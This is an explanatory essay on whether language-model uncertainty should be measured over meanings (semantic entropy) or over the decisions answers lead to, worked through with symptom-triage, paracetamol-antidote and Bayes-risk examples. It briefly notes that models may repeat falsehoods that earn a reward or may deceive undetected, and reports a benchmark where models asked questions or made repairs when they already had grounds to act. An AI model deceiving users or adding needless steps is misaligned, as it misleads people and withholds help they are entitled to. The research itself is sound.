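# Should AI uncertainty be measured over meanings or over the decisions they would lead to?

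## Answers, meanings and decisions: the basic ideas

Uncertainty estimation for language models is meant to measure how far a user should rely on a model's answer. Many methods use the fact that a model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. The answers may differ only in wording, or in what they assert, or in what a reader would do next, and researchers disagree about which differences to count. Some measure how widely the answers vary in meaning, while others measure how much better the user's choice would turn out if the uncertainty were removed. The two measures can rank a pair of questions in opposite orders, which matters when a system uses one of them to decide when to warn the user or call in a person.

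### How one question yields many answers

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers run the model repeatedly and count the results. If 19 runs out of 20 end in the same answer, they estimate its probability at 95%. Someone using a chatbot normally sees the answer from only one run.

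The distribution over answers also depends on the sampling settings. Before computing the probabilities, the software divides every logit by a number called the temperature. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), a philosophical paper on whether models have degrees of belief, explains that a low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, so repeated answers look alike, while a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Another setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. With p near zero, almost every run gives the same text. Two laboratories can therefore get different distributions from the same model if they use different settings.

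### Words, meanings and actions

"France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" are different strings, but a model that produces each half the time is not uncertain in any way a reader would care about, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) pointed out in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They sort the sampled answers into meaning clusters, which are groups of answers that mean the same thing. A meaning can have a probability because an event can be any set of strings, as Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that express it.

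Answers with different meanings may or may not lead to different actions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that sometimes names KRAS G12C as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (incorrect). The wrong answer loses a student an exam mark, but the same answer, with the same wording and meaning, could lead a doctor matching a drug to a tumour to choose the wrong treatment.

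Physicians who test chatbots already work with all three levels. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 respiratory questions twice to each of three chatbots, in separate conversations. Their reviewers disregarded differences in wording, and counted a pair of answers as inconsistent only if the interpretation or the patient's likely action changed. By that standard ChatGPT-5.5 was consistent on 94.0% of questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89.3% and Grok 4.1 on 84.7%. For the remaining 6 to 15% of questions, then, what the patient did next could depend on which of the two answers came up. (Sampling may not explain all of this. The team worked through public web interfaces and could not see the temperature, or whether a company had changed its model between the two rounds.)

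### Entropy

Entropy condenses a distribution into one number for its spread. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes 2 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which of the four is true.

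Entropy depends on what counts as an outcome. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy over the three strings is 1.36 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning combines the two Paris answers, so the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. This second figure is called the semantic entropy.

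Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, reserve "uncertainty" for the dispersion over all possible answers and "confidence" for the probability that one specific answer is correct. People often use the two words interchangeably, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

### States, actions and losses

Decision theory describes the same situation with different parts. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, a set of lecture notes, builds it up from a hidden state of the world, an action, and a utility that depends on both. The agent sees some evidence, works out how probable each state is given that evidence, and picks the action with the highest average utility. Loss is utility with the sign reversed, so the same agent picks the action with the lowest expected loss:

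$$L(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,\ell(a,s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, and $\ell(a,s)$ is the loss from action $a$ if $s$ is the true state.

For example, a user describes symptoms to an AI assistant and must choose between staying home and going to hospital. The state is the user's actual condition. The losses are as follows.

| Action | Harmless condition | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
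| Stay home | 0 | 100 |
| Go to hospital | 3 | 3 |

The loss of 3 represents the fare, the hours of waiting and the worry, which the user faces whatever the doctors find. We also make the optimistic assumption that a heart attack does no further harm once the user reaches the hospital. If the probability of a heart attack is 0.05, staying home has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5. Going to hospital has an expected loss of 3, so the user should go.

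The two actions break even at a probability of 3%. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses the general form of this conversion in decision problems for models: if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, one should act once the probability passes one third. Here a needless trip is 3 worse than staying home, and wrongly staying home is 97 worse than going, so the threshold is 3/(3 + 97), the same 3%.

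Changing the losses can change the advice even when the medical facts stay the same. For someone who lives four hours from a hospital, the trip might carry a loss of 10, and at a 5% risk staying home would then have the lower expected loss. Some readers will take this as a sign that 100 is too low a loss for a heart attack, and they may well be right. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) states the general point that the same risk justifies different actions under different utilities, and justifies no action when nobody has stated the utilities.

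The example is simple but realistic. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that, among other things, advises people how urgently to seek care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* announced the first independent safety evaluation of the tool a month later. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, gives the main figures. Researchers gave the tool 60 written cases under 16 conditions each and compared its 960 responses with urgency levels that three physicians had assigned. The tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of true emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases. A plain error count would treat those two failures alike, while the table of losses above assigns them different losses.

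### Two users with symptoms

Suppose the assistant's developer samples many answers for each of two users and, for now, that the share of each answer equals the probability of the corresponding condition.

In case 1, the answers divide equally among four minor illnesses that are all treated with rest: a common cold, mild influenza, a viral sore throat and laryngitis. In case 2, 95% of the answers are muscle strain and 5% are heart attack.

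| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over meanings | 2 bits | 0.286 bits |
| Expected loss of staying home | 0 | 5 |
| Expected loss of going to hospital | 3 | 3 |
| Best action under present beliefs | Stay home | Go to hospital |
| Best action if the user learned the state | Stay home, whichever illness it is | Stay home for a strain, go to hospital for a heart attack |

Case 1 has seven times the entropy of case 2, but the choice is already clear because the user should stay home whether the illness is a cold or influenza. Even a perfect diagnosis would not change the plan. In case 2 the answers agree almost completely, but a diagnosis would matter a great deal. Going to hospital is the better choice, yet 95 out of 100 users will make an unnecessary trip that a good enough test could have prevented. The expected value of perfect information, and its counterpart for imperfect tests,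 measure the benefit of avoiding those trips.

A system that adds a warning whenever the entropy exceeds 1 bit would warn the user with a cold but not the user who may be having a heart attack. A system that reported the most frequent answer would do no better in case 2, because that answer, "muscle strain," would encourage the user to stay home.

The distinction between the two cases has begun to appear in tests of language models. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) separates uncertainty that can stay unresolved from obstacles that a model must resolve before acting. The models in its benchmark could recognize when they needed to ask a question or make a repair, but they also did so when they already had grounds to act. In case 1, a model with that habit would question a tired person about their throat for no benefit.

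The example is somewhat contrived because it assumes that the user will use the answer only to choose between home and hospital. If the user is due to visit a newborn tomorrow, influenza and laryngitis are no longer interchangeable, and the 2 bits in case 1 start to matter.

### Three positions

Kuhn and colleagues, and later Farquhar and colleagues, developed the meaning view. On this view, a system should measure how much its answers vary in meaning, because it can do so without knowing what the user has in mind.

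The decision view is that reasoning should start from the action and its losses, so uncertainty matters only as far as it affects the choice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers a formal basis for this view.

One view, which draws on a result in the same paper, connects the two approaches by treating entropy as an expected loss. Someone announces a probability for every possible answer, and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they announced for the true one.

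### Frequencies are not yet beliefs

The arithmetic for case 2 treated a 5% share of the answers as a 5% chance of a heart attack, but nothing guarantees that the two are equal. Baan and colleagues note that probability can mean either the frequency of a repeatable event or a degree of belief, and that both obey the same mathematics. The shared mathematics makes them easy to confuse. A share of sampled answers is a frequency of outputs, whereas the user needs a well-founded belief about their own chance of a heart attack.

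Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that the randomness in a sampled answer comes from drawing tokens, not from uncertainty about the world. Treating that randomness as uncertainty about the world requires an assumption that work on sampling usually leaves unstated.

The sampling temperature can change which decision is recommended. Suppose, for simplicity, that "strain" and "heart attack" are single tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5% at a temperature of 1. The probability of "heart attack" falls to 0.3% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 19% at a temperature of 2. The expected loss of staying home therefore falls from 5 to about 0.3 at the lower temperature and rises to about 19 at the higher one. At the lower temperature the recommendation flips to staying home, although neither the patient nor the model has changed.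 *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* proposes a temperature of 1 with no top-p restriction as the least arbitrary choice, since models are usually trained at that temperature, but finds no account of why the resulting frequencies should track a belief even then.

The measured entropy also depends on the number of samples. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question in their main experiments. With ten draws, an answer with a 5% probability is missing about 60% of the time, and the measured entropy in case 2 would then be zero.

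The best evidence is mixed on whether the frequency of a model's answers matches how often they are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They then checked whether the models were calibrated, meaning that when the leading answer had, say, a 70% share, it was right 70% of the time. Across more than 650 experiments, base models (those trained only to predict text) were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Models with further training to follow instructions often were not, and were typically overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning upset calibration on mathematics even in base models. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was far too low. The assistants that people consult about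 chest pain have had the further training, and many of them reason before answering, so the models found to be well calibrated are the ones patients are least likely to use.

Other results support this. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an older model, may pick 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. They also describe models that correctly state a coin's 70% chance of heads when the prompt gives it, but do not produce "heads" with a matching probability. Matta and colleagues found that, 31% of the time, a reasoning model's sampled answers implied less confidence on a question than on a harder question containing it, which no consistent set of beliefs allows.

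Neither measuring uncertainty over meanings nor measuring it over decisions catches a model that makes the same mistake every time. If a model answers "muscle strain" in all fifty runs to a person having a heart attack, the entropy is zero and so is the computed loss of staying home. Farquhar, quoted by the University of Oxford (2024), acknowledged this limit of semantic entropy: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Xiao and colleagues likewise treat their consistency scores only as a measure of stability, since two answers can agree and both be unsafe.

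A developer can also estimate a model's uncertainty by making different requests about the same case, instead of repeating one prompt. Smolin and Wilder gave models 16 requests about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, some for a probability and others for a decision, and inferred the single degree of belief that best explained all the responses. For the most capable models, this number was quite good at predicting responses it had not been fitted to, and a directly stated probability was a fairly good estimate of it. The inferred belief can still be wrong about the patient, even when it predicts the model's responses.

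Calibration would close part of that gap. Simeone gives a proof that if a predictor is calibrated, acting on its probabilities as though they were true is the best policy, on average, for anyone with no other information. This guarantee is limited because a predictor can be calibrated without distinguishing between users. If 5% of users with chest pain are having a heart attack, an assistant that assigns each of them a 5% probability is perfectly calibrated, and with the losses above it sends them all to hospital.

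## The case for measuring uncertainty over meanings

In most machine learning problems, the possible outputs exclude one another. A picture that belongs in class 17 does not also belong in class 29. But Kuhn and colleagues point out that almost any answer a language model could give means the same as many other possible answers. Entropy over strings therefore mixes uncertainty about what to assert with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

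The phrasing of an answer doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to trust it, because only what the answer asserts can be true or false. A model asked the same question ten times may be reliable if it states the same fact in different words each time, but not if it states a different fact each time in the same sentence pattern.

Farquhar and colleagues narrow the focus further, to what they call confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. "Arbitrary" means that the claim depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the software's random draws. If a model names a different target for a cancer drug when the seed changes, it probably never learned the target. They exclude misconceptions absorbed from training text, falsehoods that earn a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, because these errors have other causes. People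 call all of these hallucinations, but Farquhar and colleagues think the shared label is unhelpful because the mechanisms differ and need separate treatment.

Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, only the model itself and a way to tell whether two answers agree. An alternative is to train a classifier on examples of right and wrong answers. Such a classifier works as long as the questions it meets later resemble its training examples, but users most need a warning when the questions are new. People also cannot label errors that they fail to notice.

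Measuring uncertainty over meanings also doesn't require a description of what the user will do. For a general-purpose assistant, this is probably the best argument in its favour. A chatbot's developer doesn't know whether a question about a cancer drug comes from a student or an oncologist, but neither can rely on an answer that changes with the random seed. Once the system detects the problem, it can decline to answer, warn the user, search for sources or hand the question to a person. The developer can build all of this before the system has any users.

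### The algorithm

The program first samples several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at a temperature of 1, with top-p set to 0.9 and sampling limited to the 50 most likely tokens at each step. They drew one more answer at a temperature of 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and checked whether that answer was correct.

The program then sorts the answers into meaning clusters by testing for entailment. One sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Two answers go into the same cluster only if each entails the other. The test has to run in both directions because "the drug targets KRAS G12C" entails "the drug targets a KRAS protein", but not vice versa.

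The program supplies the question along with each pair of answers because an answer's meaning can depend on the question. "Paris" by itself asserts nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

A second language model classifies whether one answer entails the other. In 2023 Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on sentence pairs labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". For sentence-length answers, the 2024 paper used GPT-3.5, whose classifications agreed well with those of human raters.

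The program puts the first answer in its own cluster. It then compares each later answer with one member of each existing cluster, adds the answer to a cluster if it and that cluster's member match in both directions, and otherwise starts a new cluster. This avoids comparing every pair, and it is valid as long as sameness of meaning is transitive, so that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

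Finally, the program adds up the probabilities within each cluster and computes the entropy of the totals. If $p_i$ is the probability of sampled answer $i$, then

$$P(c)=\frac{\sum_{i \in c} p_i}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

where the lower sum in the fraction runs over all the sampled answers. (Both papers use natural logarithms, which make every figure about 0.69 times as large as it is in bits.)

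Each added token lowers an answer's probability, so a long correct sentence could get almost no weight compared with a short wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replace the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean. They admit that this has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

Many companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. For these models, a discrete version sets $P(c)$ to the share of sampled answers that fall into cluster $c$. Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities when they ran their experiments. On the open models, where they could compute both versions, the discrete one did about as well.

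### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers "What is the antidote to a paracetamol overdose?" ten times, as follows:

- "Acetylcysteine", "N-acetylcysteine", "NAC", "It's acetylcysteine", "The antidote is acetylcysteine", "Doctors give acetylcysteine" and "Acetylcysteine, also known as NAC"
- "Naloxone" and "The antidote is naloxone"
- "Activated charcoal"

Acetylcysteine is correct. Naloxone reverses opioids, and charcoal can limit how much of the drug the body absorbs but is not an antidote. With the answers in this order, the program makes 11 comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. Suppose also that the answers' length-adjusted probabilities, invented for this example, add up as shown here.

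| Meaning cluster | Number of answers | Share of answers | Summed probabilities | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylcysteine | 7 | 0.70 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Naloxone | 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Activated charcoal | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Semantic entropy | | 1.16 bits | | 0.88 bits |

The discrete version gives 1.16 bits and the full version 0.88. The ten strings are all different, so counting strings instead of meanings would give 3.32 bits, the highest value possible for ten answers. A reader who saw only that figure would think the model had no idea of the antidote, but seven of its ten answers are right.

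### How well it detects errors

Both papers evaluate the measure by how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. Their main statistic is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a developer cannot use it to choose a threshold. It also treats every error as equally bad.

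Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models similar to the early GPT models, at sizes up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 trivia questions and about 8,000 questions about passages given to the model. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.83 on the trivia, against 0.80 for a length-adjusted entropy over strings, and 0.77 against 0.75 on the passages. These gains are small. The number of different meanings among the model's ten answers to each trivia question is more persuasive evidence. It averaged 3.89 when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right.

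Results were best at a sampling temperature of 0.5, where the answers were varied enough to be informative but still mostly sensible. At 1.5 many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the judge's accuracy fell from over 92% to 61%.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a wider range of tests in their 2024 paper. They used six chat models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Some of the questions came with source passages, which they withheld because the models made too few errors to study when given them. They used GPT-4 to mark the models' answers against reference answers.

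| Method | Average AUC over 30 combinations of model and question set |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, known as P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

To compute P(True), the researchers showed the model its own sampled answers and some solved examples, asked whether one particular answer was true, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". P(True) improved with model size, and the researchers expected it might become more competitive in very capable models. The trained classifier did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets, as expected from the argument against labelled examples. Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across all model families and sizes.

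The paper presents 0.790 as a lower bound. The marking counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method is not designed to find, so the score for confabulations alone should be higher. It also concludes that confabulations made up a large part of these models' errors. That may well have been true of models answering from memory in 2023, but today's models could make a different mix of errors.

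Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. The team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with modest Wikipedia pages and split the text into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim would answer, then answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its six questions. This method outperformed both P(True) and simply asking whether the claim was likely to be true, although P(True) was slightly more accurate once the system discarded more than the most doubtful fifth of the claims. Most of the method's errors came from poorly targeted questions.

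More recent evidence from a reasoning model supports the same conclusion. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers that agreed as the model's confidence. This measure, which is closely related to semantic entropy, separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for two methods that asked the model about its own answer. However, clustering the answers did not remove noise caused by the wording of the question. Rewording a question without changing its meaning changed the confidence by 0.16 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a good reason to rephrase questions as well, which Farquhar and colleagues had suggested as an extension of their method.

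In 2025, researchers in women's health tested semantic entropy on 1,670 questions from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, asking GPT-4o each question ten times. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's wording was. On 105 questions where specialists judged the answers, the AUC was 0.97 for semantic entropy and 0.57 for perplexity.

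The impressive 0.97 comes from a small subset, and the 0.76 from the full set is much closer to the earlier results. Clustering succeeded on only 30% of the questions, although the scores remained informative when it was incomplete. These were also examination questions with short, agreed answers, which are easier to cluster than answers to the questions a patient might type.

### Estimating the entropy from ten answers

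Each extra sample takes about as much computing as generating another answer. Yarin Gal, the senior author of the 2024 paper, told the University of Oxford that the extra computing is worth it where reliability matters. Most researchers still stop at ten samples, which tends to make the entropy estimate too low because the discrete version assumes that the sample contains every possible meaning.

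Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow their solution. If many species turned up exactly once, there are probably others that did not turn up. With $n$ answers, of which $f_1$ are the only ones in their cluster, an estimate of how much of the distribution the sample has covered is

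$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

A corrected entropy, which two statisticians, Chao and Shen, devised for ecology, is then

$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \log_2 (\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of answers in cluster $i$. Multiplying by $\hat C$ shrinks the observed shares to leave room for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that probability appears at least once in $n$ draws, so rare meanings receive extra weight on behalf of similar ones that the sample missed. In the paracetamol example only the charcoal answer stands alone. The coverage is therefore 0.9, and the entropy rises from 1.16 to 1.45 bits.

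If all ten answers differ in meaning, the coverage estimate falls to zero and the correction breaks down. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, computed from the judge's scores for how strongly each answer entails the others. They tested the combined method on five models of up to 12 billion parameters and four question sets, treating the entropy of 100 samples as the true value. Their estimate from ten samples was the closest to that value in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error of the usual method ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the models, compared with 0.69 to 0.83 for theirs.

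In the same paper, two estimates of how many meanings the model could produce, including the combined estimate just described, detected wrong answers better than any of the entropy estimates. Both ignore how probable each meaning is. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues had found that a plain count of clusters did somewhat worse than the entropy (0.79 against 0.83 on trivia). With only ten samples, each meaning's share of the samples is very noisy, so ignoring the shares may lose little. Still, the result is slightly awkward for semantic entropy, because if entropy over meanings is the right quantity, a good estimate of it should beat a count.

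Corrections of this kind don't help the user in case 2 when all ten sampled answers are "strain" and none is "heart attack". The formula uses the meanings that appeared only once to estimate how much is missing. Here there are none, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the corrected entropy is zero, the same as the uncorrected entropy.

### When the judge is wrong

The entropy comes out too high when the judge labels a paraphrase as a different meaning, which splits a cluster, and too low when it labels two different meanings as the same, which merges two clusters. Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa's labels by hand on 300 samples from each question set and found that about 93% were correct for trivia questions and 95% for questions about passages.

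A single clustering mistake can matter when there are only ten answers. If the judge fails to recognize "NAC" as an abbreviation and leaves it in its own cluster, the discrete entropy in the paracetamol example rises from 1.16 to 1.57 bits. The correction for unseen meanings adds to the error because it treats each lone answer as a sign of more unseen meanings, so the corrected estimate rises from 1.45 to 2.05 bits. McCabe and colleagues mention that missed paraphrases can raise the estimate, but they took the clusters as given and did not test different judges.

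Yu and Liu (2026), in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, prove that measuring the judge's error rates and correcting for them is harder if the judge recognizes some meanings more easily than others. That could happen if the answers expressing one meaning are short and those expressing another are long.

In this model, the judge labels two answers equivalent with probability $q$ if their meanings differ, and with probability $q + \Delta w_c$ if both have meaning $c$. $\Delta$ is the judge's overall strength, and $w_c$ is its sensitivity to meaning $c$. Even someone who knows these numbers exactly cannot correct an individual verdict, because the right correction depends on the answers' meaning, which is unknown.

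A judge usually has to be stronger if it is more sensitive to some meanings than to others. Suppose there are three meanings and the number of answers, $n$, grows. If the judge is equally sensitive to every meaning, accurate estimates are eventually possible even if $\Delta$ shrinks as $n$ grows, provided that it shrinks more slowly than $n^{-3/4}$. For almost every unequal pattern of sensitivities, $\Delta$ must shrink more slowly than $n^{-5/8}$, which is a stricter requirement. This is true even if the uneven judge recognizes every meaning at least as well as the even one.

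The theorem deals with very large samples and judges whose verdicts depend only weakly on the meaning. Its practical importance is unclear for ten answers and a judge that is right 90% of the time. But it does show that we can't assume a judge with known error rates is as good as one that makes no errors.

### Errors that the model repeats

A model that keeps making the same error has low semantic entropy, as the researchers who developed the method concede. Kuhn and colleagues also noted that the measure does not protect against a model capable of deception. Farquhar told the University of Oxford that AI's most dangerous failures come when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic".

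Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, show how much is lost on questions that invite this kind of error. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, which models pick up from human writing and repeat with confidence. They sampled five answers per question and clustered them in the usual way. The mean semantic entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. For comparison, five answers that all disagreed would score 1.61 in natural logarithms. The incorrect answers were slightly more varied, but only slightly, and the AUC was 0.58. (Five samples at a temperature of 0.7 will also miss more variation than ten at a temperature of 1, so the setup may have cost the measure a little.)

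Probes did far better on the same questions, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92. A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) to predict whether an answer is correct. The activations evidently contain information about correctness that the variation among sampled answers does not reflect.

Probes still can't replace measuring uncertainty over meanings, because they need labelled answers, although Cho and colleagues got most of the performance with 25 labels on one small model. They also gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers to process, and left open whether the probes would work as well on text a model writes itself.

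The probes also did poorly on unfamiliar question sets. When trained on TruthfulQA alone, they scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets. On a fourth they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Training on several sets together raised the scores on unfamiliar sets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for most of the larger models. Farquhar and colleagues had warned about this weakness in methods that learn from labelled examples, and the results partly support their case for a method without labels.

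The advantage of probes is also specific to misconceptions. On three sets of ordinary questions, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, about the same as a detector based on that model's activations. On TruthfulQA, P(True) fell to 0.48. So methods that rely on the model's output can work well when its wrong answers come with signs of uncertainty, but they fail when it has learned something false from its training text. Developers cannot always predict which kind of question a user will ask.

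The opposite mistake, measuring high uncertainty when every answer is correct, is less dangerous but easy to produce. If someone asks for the name of a chemical element and the model names ten different ones, semantic entropy reaches 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers, though all ten are correct. McCabe and colleagues included questions with up to 722 acceptable answers, and they describe the measures they tested as indicators of semantic diversity, not direct measures of factual error.

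### How fine is a meaning?

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which their method fails. When a model was asked "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?", one sampled answer was 1998 and two were 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate clusters and flagged a confabulation, although the answers did not contradict each other. The three answers have an entropy of 0.92 bits if the year and the full date count as different meanings, and zero if they do not.

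The correct way of counting depends on what the answer is for. The two answers are equivalent if someone only needs the year the service launched, but a lawyer who needs to know whether the launch came before a contract expired in September 1998 needs the full date. The paper similarly notes that the distinction would have been right in some contexts and that clustering takes judgement.

For the biographies, they used a looser rule that counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This puts 1998 and 1 October 1998 together, but it can make the clusters depend on the order in which answers are compared. A third answer, 3 May 1998, would contradict 1 October 1998, though both dates are compatible with 1998. If the program processes the bare year first and compares each later answer with it, all three end up in one cluster and the entropy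 is zero, despite the two incompatible dates. If it processes the two full dates first, it forms two clusters and the entropy is 0.92 bits. Kuhn and colleagues had noticed that clusters could depend on the order when the judge was slightly too lenient, but saw no noticeable problem in practice. Under the looser rule, the order can matter even with a perfect judge.

Merging clusters of answers can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged, so a developer who groups answers coarsely will never measure more uncertainty than one who groups them finely. At one extreme, every string has its own meaning, and at the other, all answers share one meaning. The method's defenders can reply that the question usually determines a sensible level of grouping between these extremes. This is mostly true for trivia questions such as "What is the capital of France?", where there is little room to argue over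 which answers mean the same thing.

But a question does not always reveal how much detail the person needs. "Acetylcysteine by mouth" and "acetylcysteine by drip" are the same answer to "What is the antidote to paracetamol?", and an examiner would give both full marks. They are different answers to "How should I give it?", and a nurse whose patient cannot stop vomiting needs to know which is right.

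## The case for measuring uncertainty by its effect on a decision

On the decision view, a missing fact matters only if learning it could change what someone does. Whether to give acetylcysteine by mouth or by drip matters to a nurse treating a patient, but not to an examiner who would give the same mark either way.

The idea is much older than language models. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes a 1931 paper in which Hosiasson, a Polish logician, imagined a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. The pictures need fine weather, so the photographer has to use the chance of rain to weigh the gain from a successful trip against the loss from a wasted one. Hosiasson also showed that, in a series of bets, someone with more information can expect to gain at least as much as someone with less.

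In the 1960s the idea became a practical method. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), developed techniques for deciding how much to sample, given what sampling costs and what it is worth. For example, how many parts a factory should test from a batch before shipping it depends on the price of a test and the cost of shipping a bad batch. Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), worked out what a company bidding for a construction contract should pay for information before it bids.

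### Uncertainty as an expected loss

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* brings this tradition to machine learning. "Aleatoric" uncertainty is supposed to come from chance and "epistemic" uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, but researchers have attached several different formulas to each word. The paper's remedy is to begin with the decision. Given someone's beliefs $p$ and a loss for every action in every state, their uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action open to them:

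$$B(p)=\min_a \sum_s p(s)\,\ell(a,s)$$

This quantity is the Bayes risk. It is 0 for the user in case 1 (four minor illnesses) and 3 for the user in case 2 (95% muscle strain, 5% heart attack).

On this definition, the loss function determines the uncertainty measure, so nobody has to choose one by taste. If someone must give a single number and their loss is the squared error, their best choice is the mean of their beliefs, and their expected loss is then the variance. Another loss function leads to Shannon entropy. Two people with identical beliefs may need different measures because their losses differ, which seems right if one lives next door to a hospital and the other lives four hours away.

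The Bayes risk includes losses that no information could remove. If the user were certainly having a heart attack, there would be nothing left to find out, but the Bayes risk would still be 3, the loss from the trip. To decide whether a test is worth having, the user needs to know how much it would lower the Bayes risk. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* calls this the expected uncertainty reduction and equates it with the expected value of sample information (EVSI) when the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

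### What a perfect diagnosis is worth

The best imaginable test would reveal the user's condition with certainty. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) compares the expected loss of choosing now with the expected loss of choosing after such a test:

$$\mathrm{EVPI}=\min_a \sum_s p(s)\,\ell(a,s)\;-\;\sum_s p(s)\,\min_a \ell(a,s)$$

Both terms use the same probabilities and losses but apply the minimum and the sum in opposite orders. In the first term, the user picks a single action for all states, while in the second the user learns the state before picking.

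Choosing now gives an expected loss of 3 in case 2. After a perfect diagnosis, the 95% with a strained muscle stay home and lose nothing, while the 5% with a heart attack go to hospital and lose 3. The average loss is then 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so the EVPI is 3 − 0.15 = 2.85. This equals the loss of 3 from a needless trip multiplied by the 95% chance that the trip is needless.

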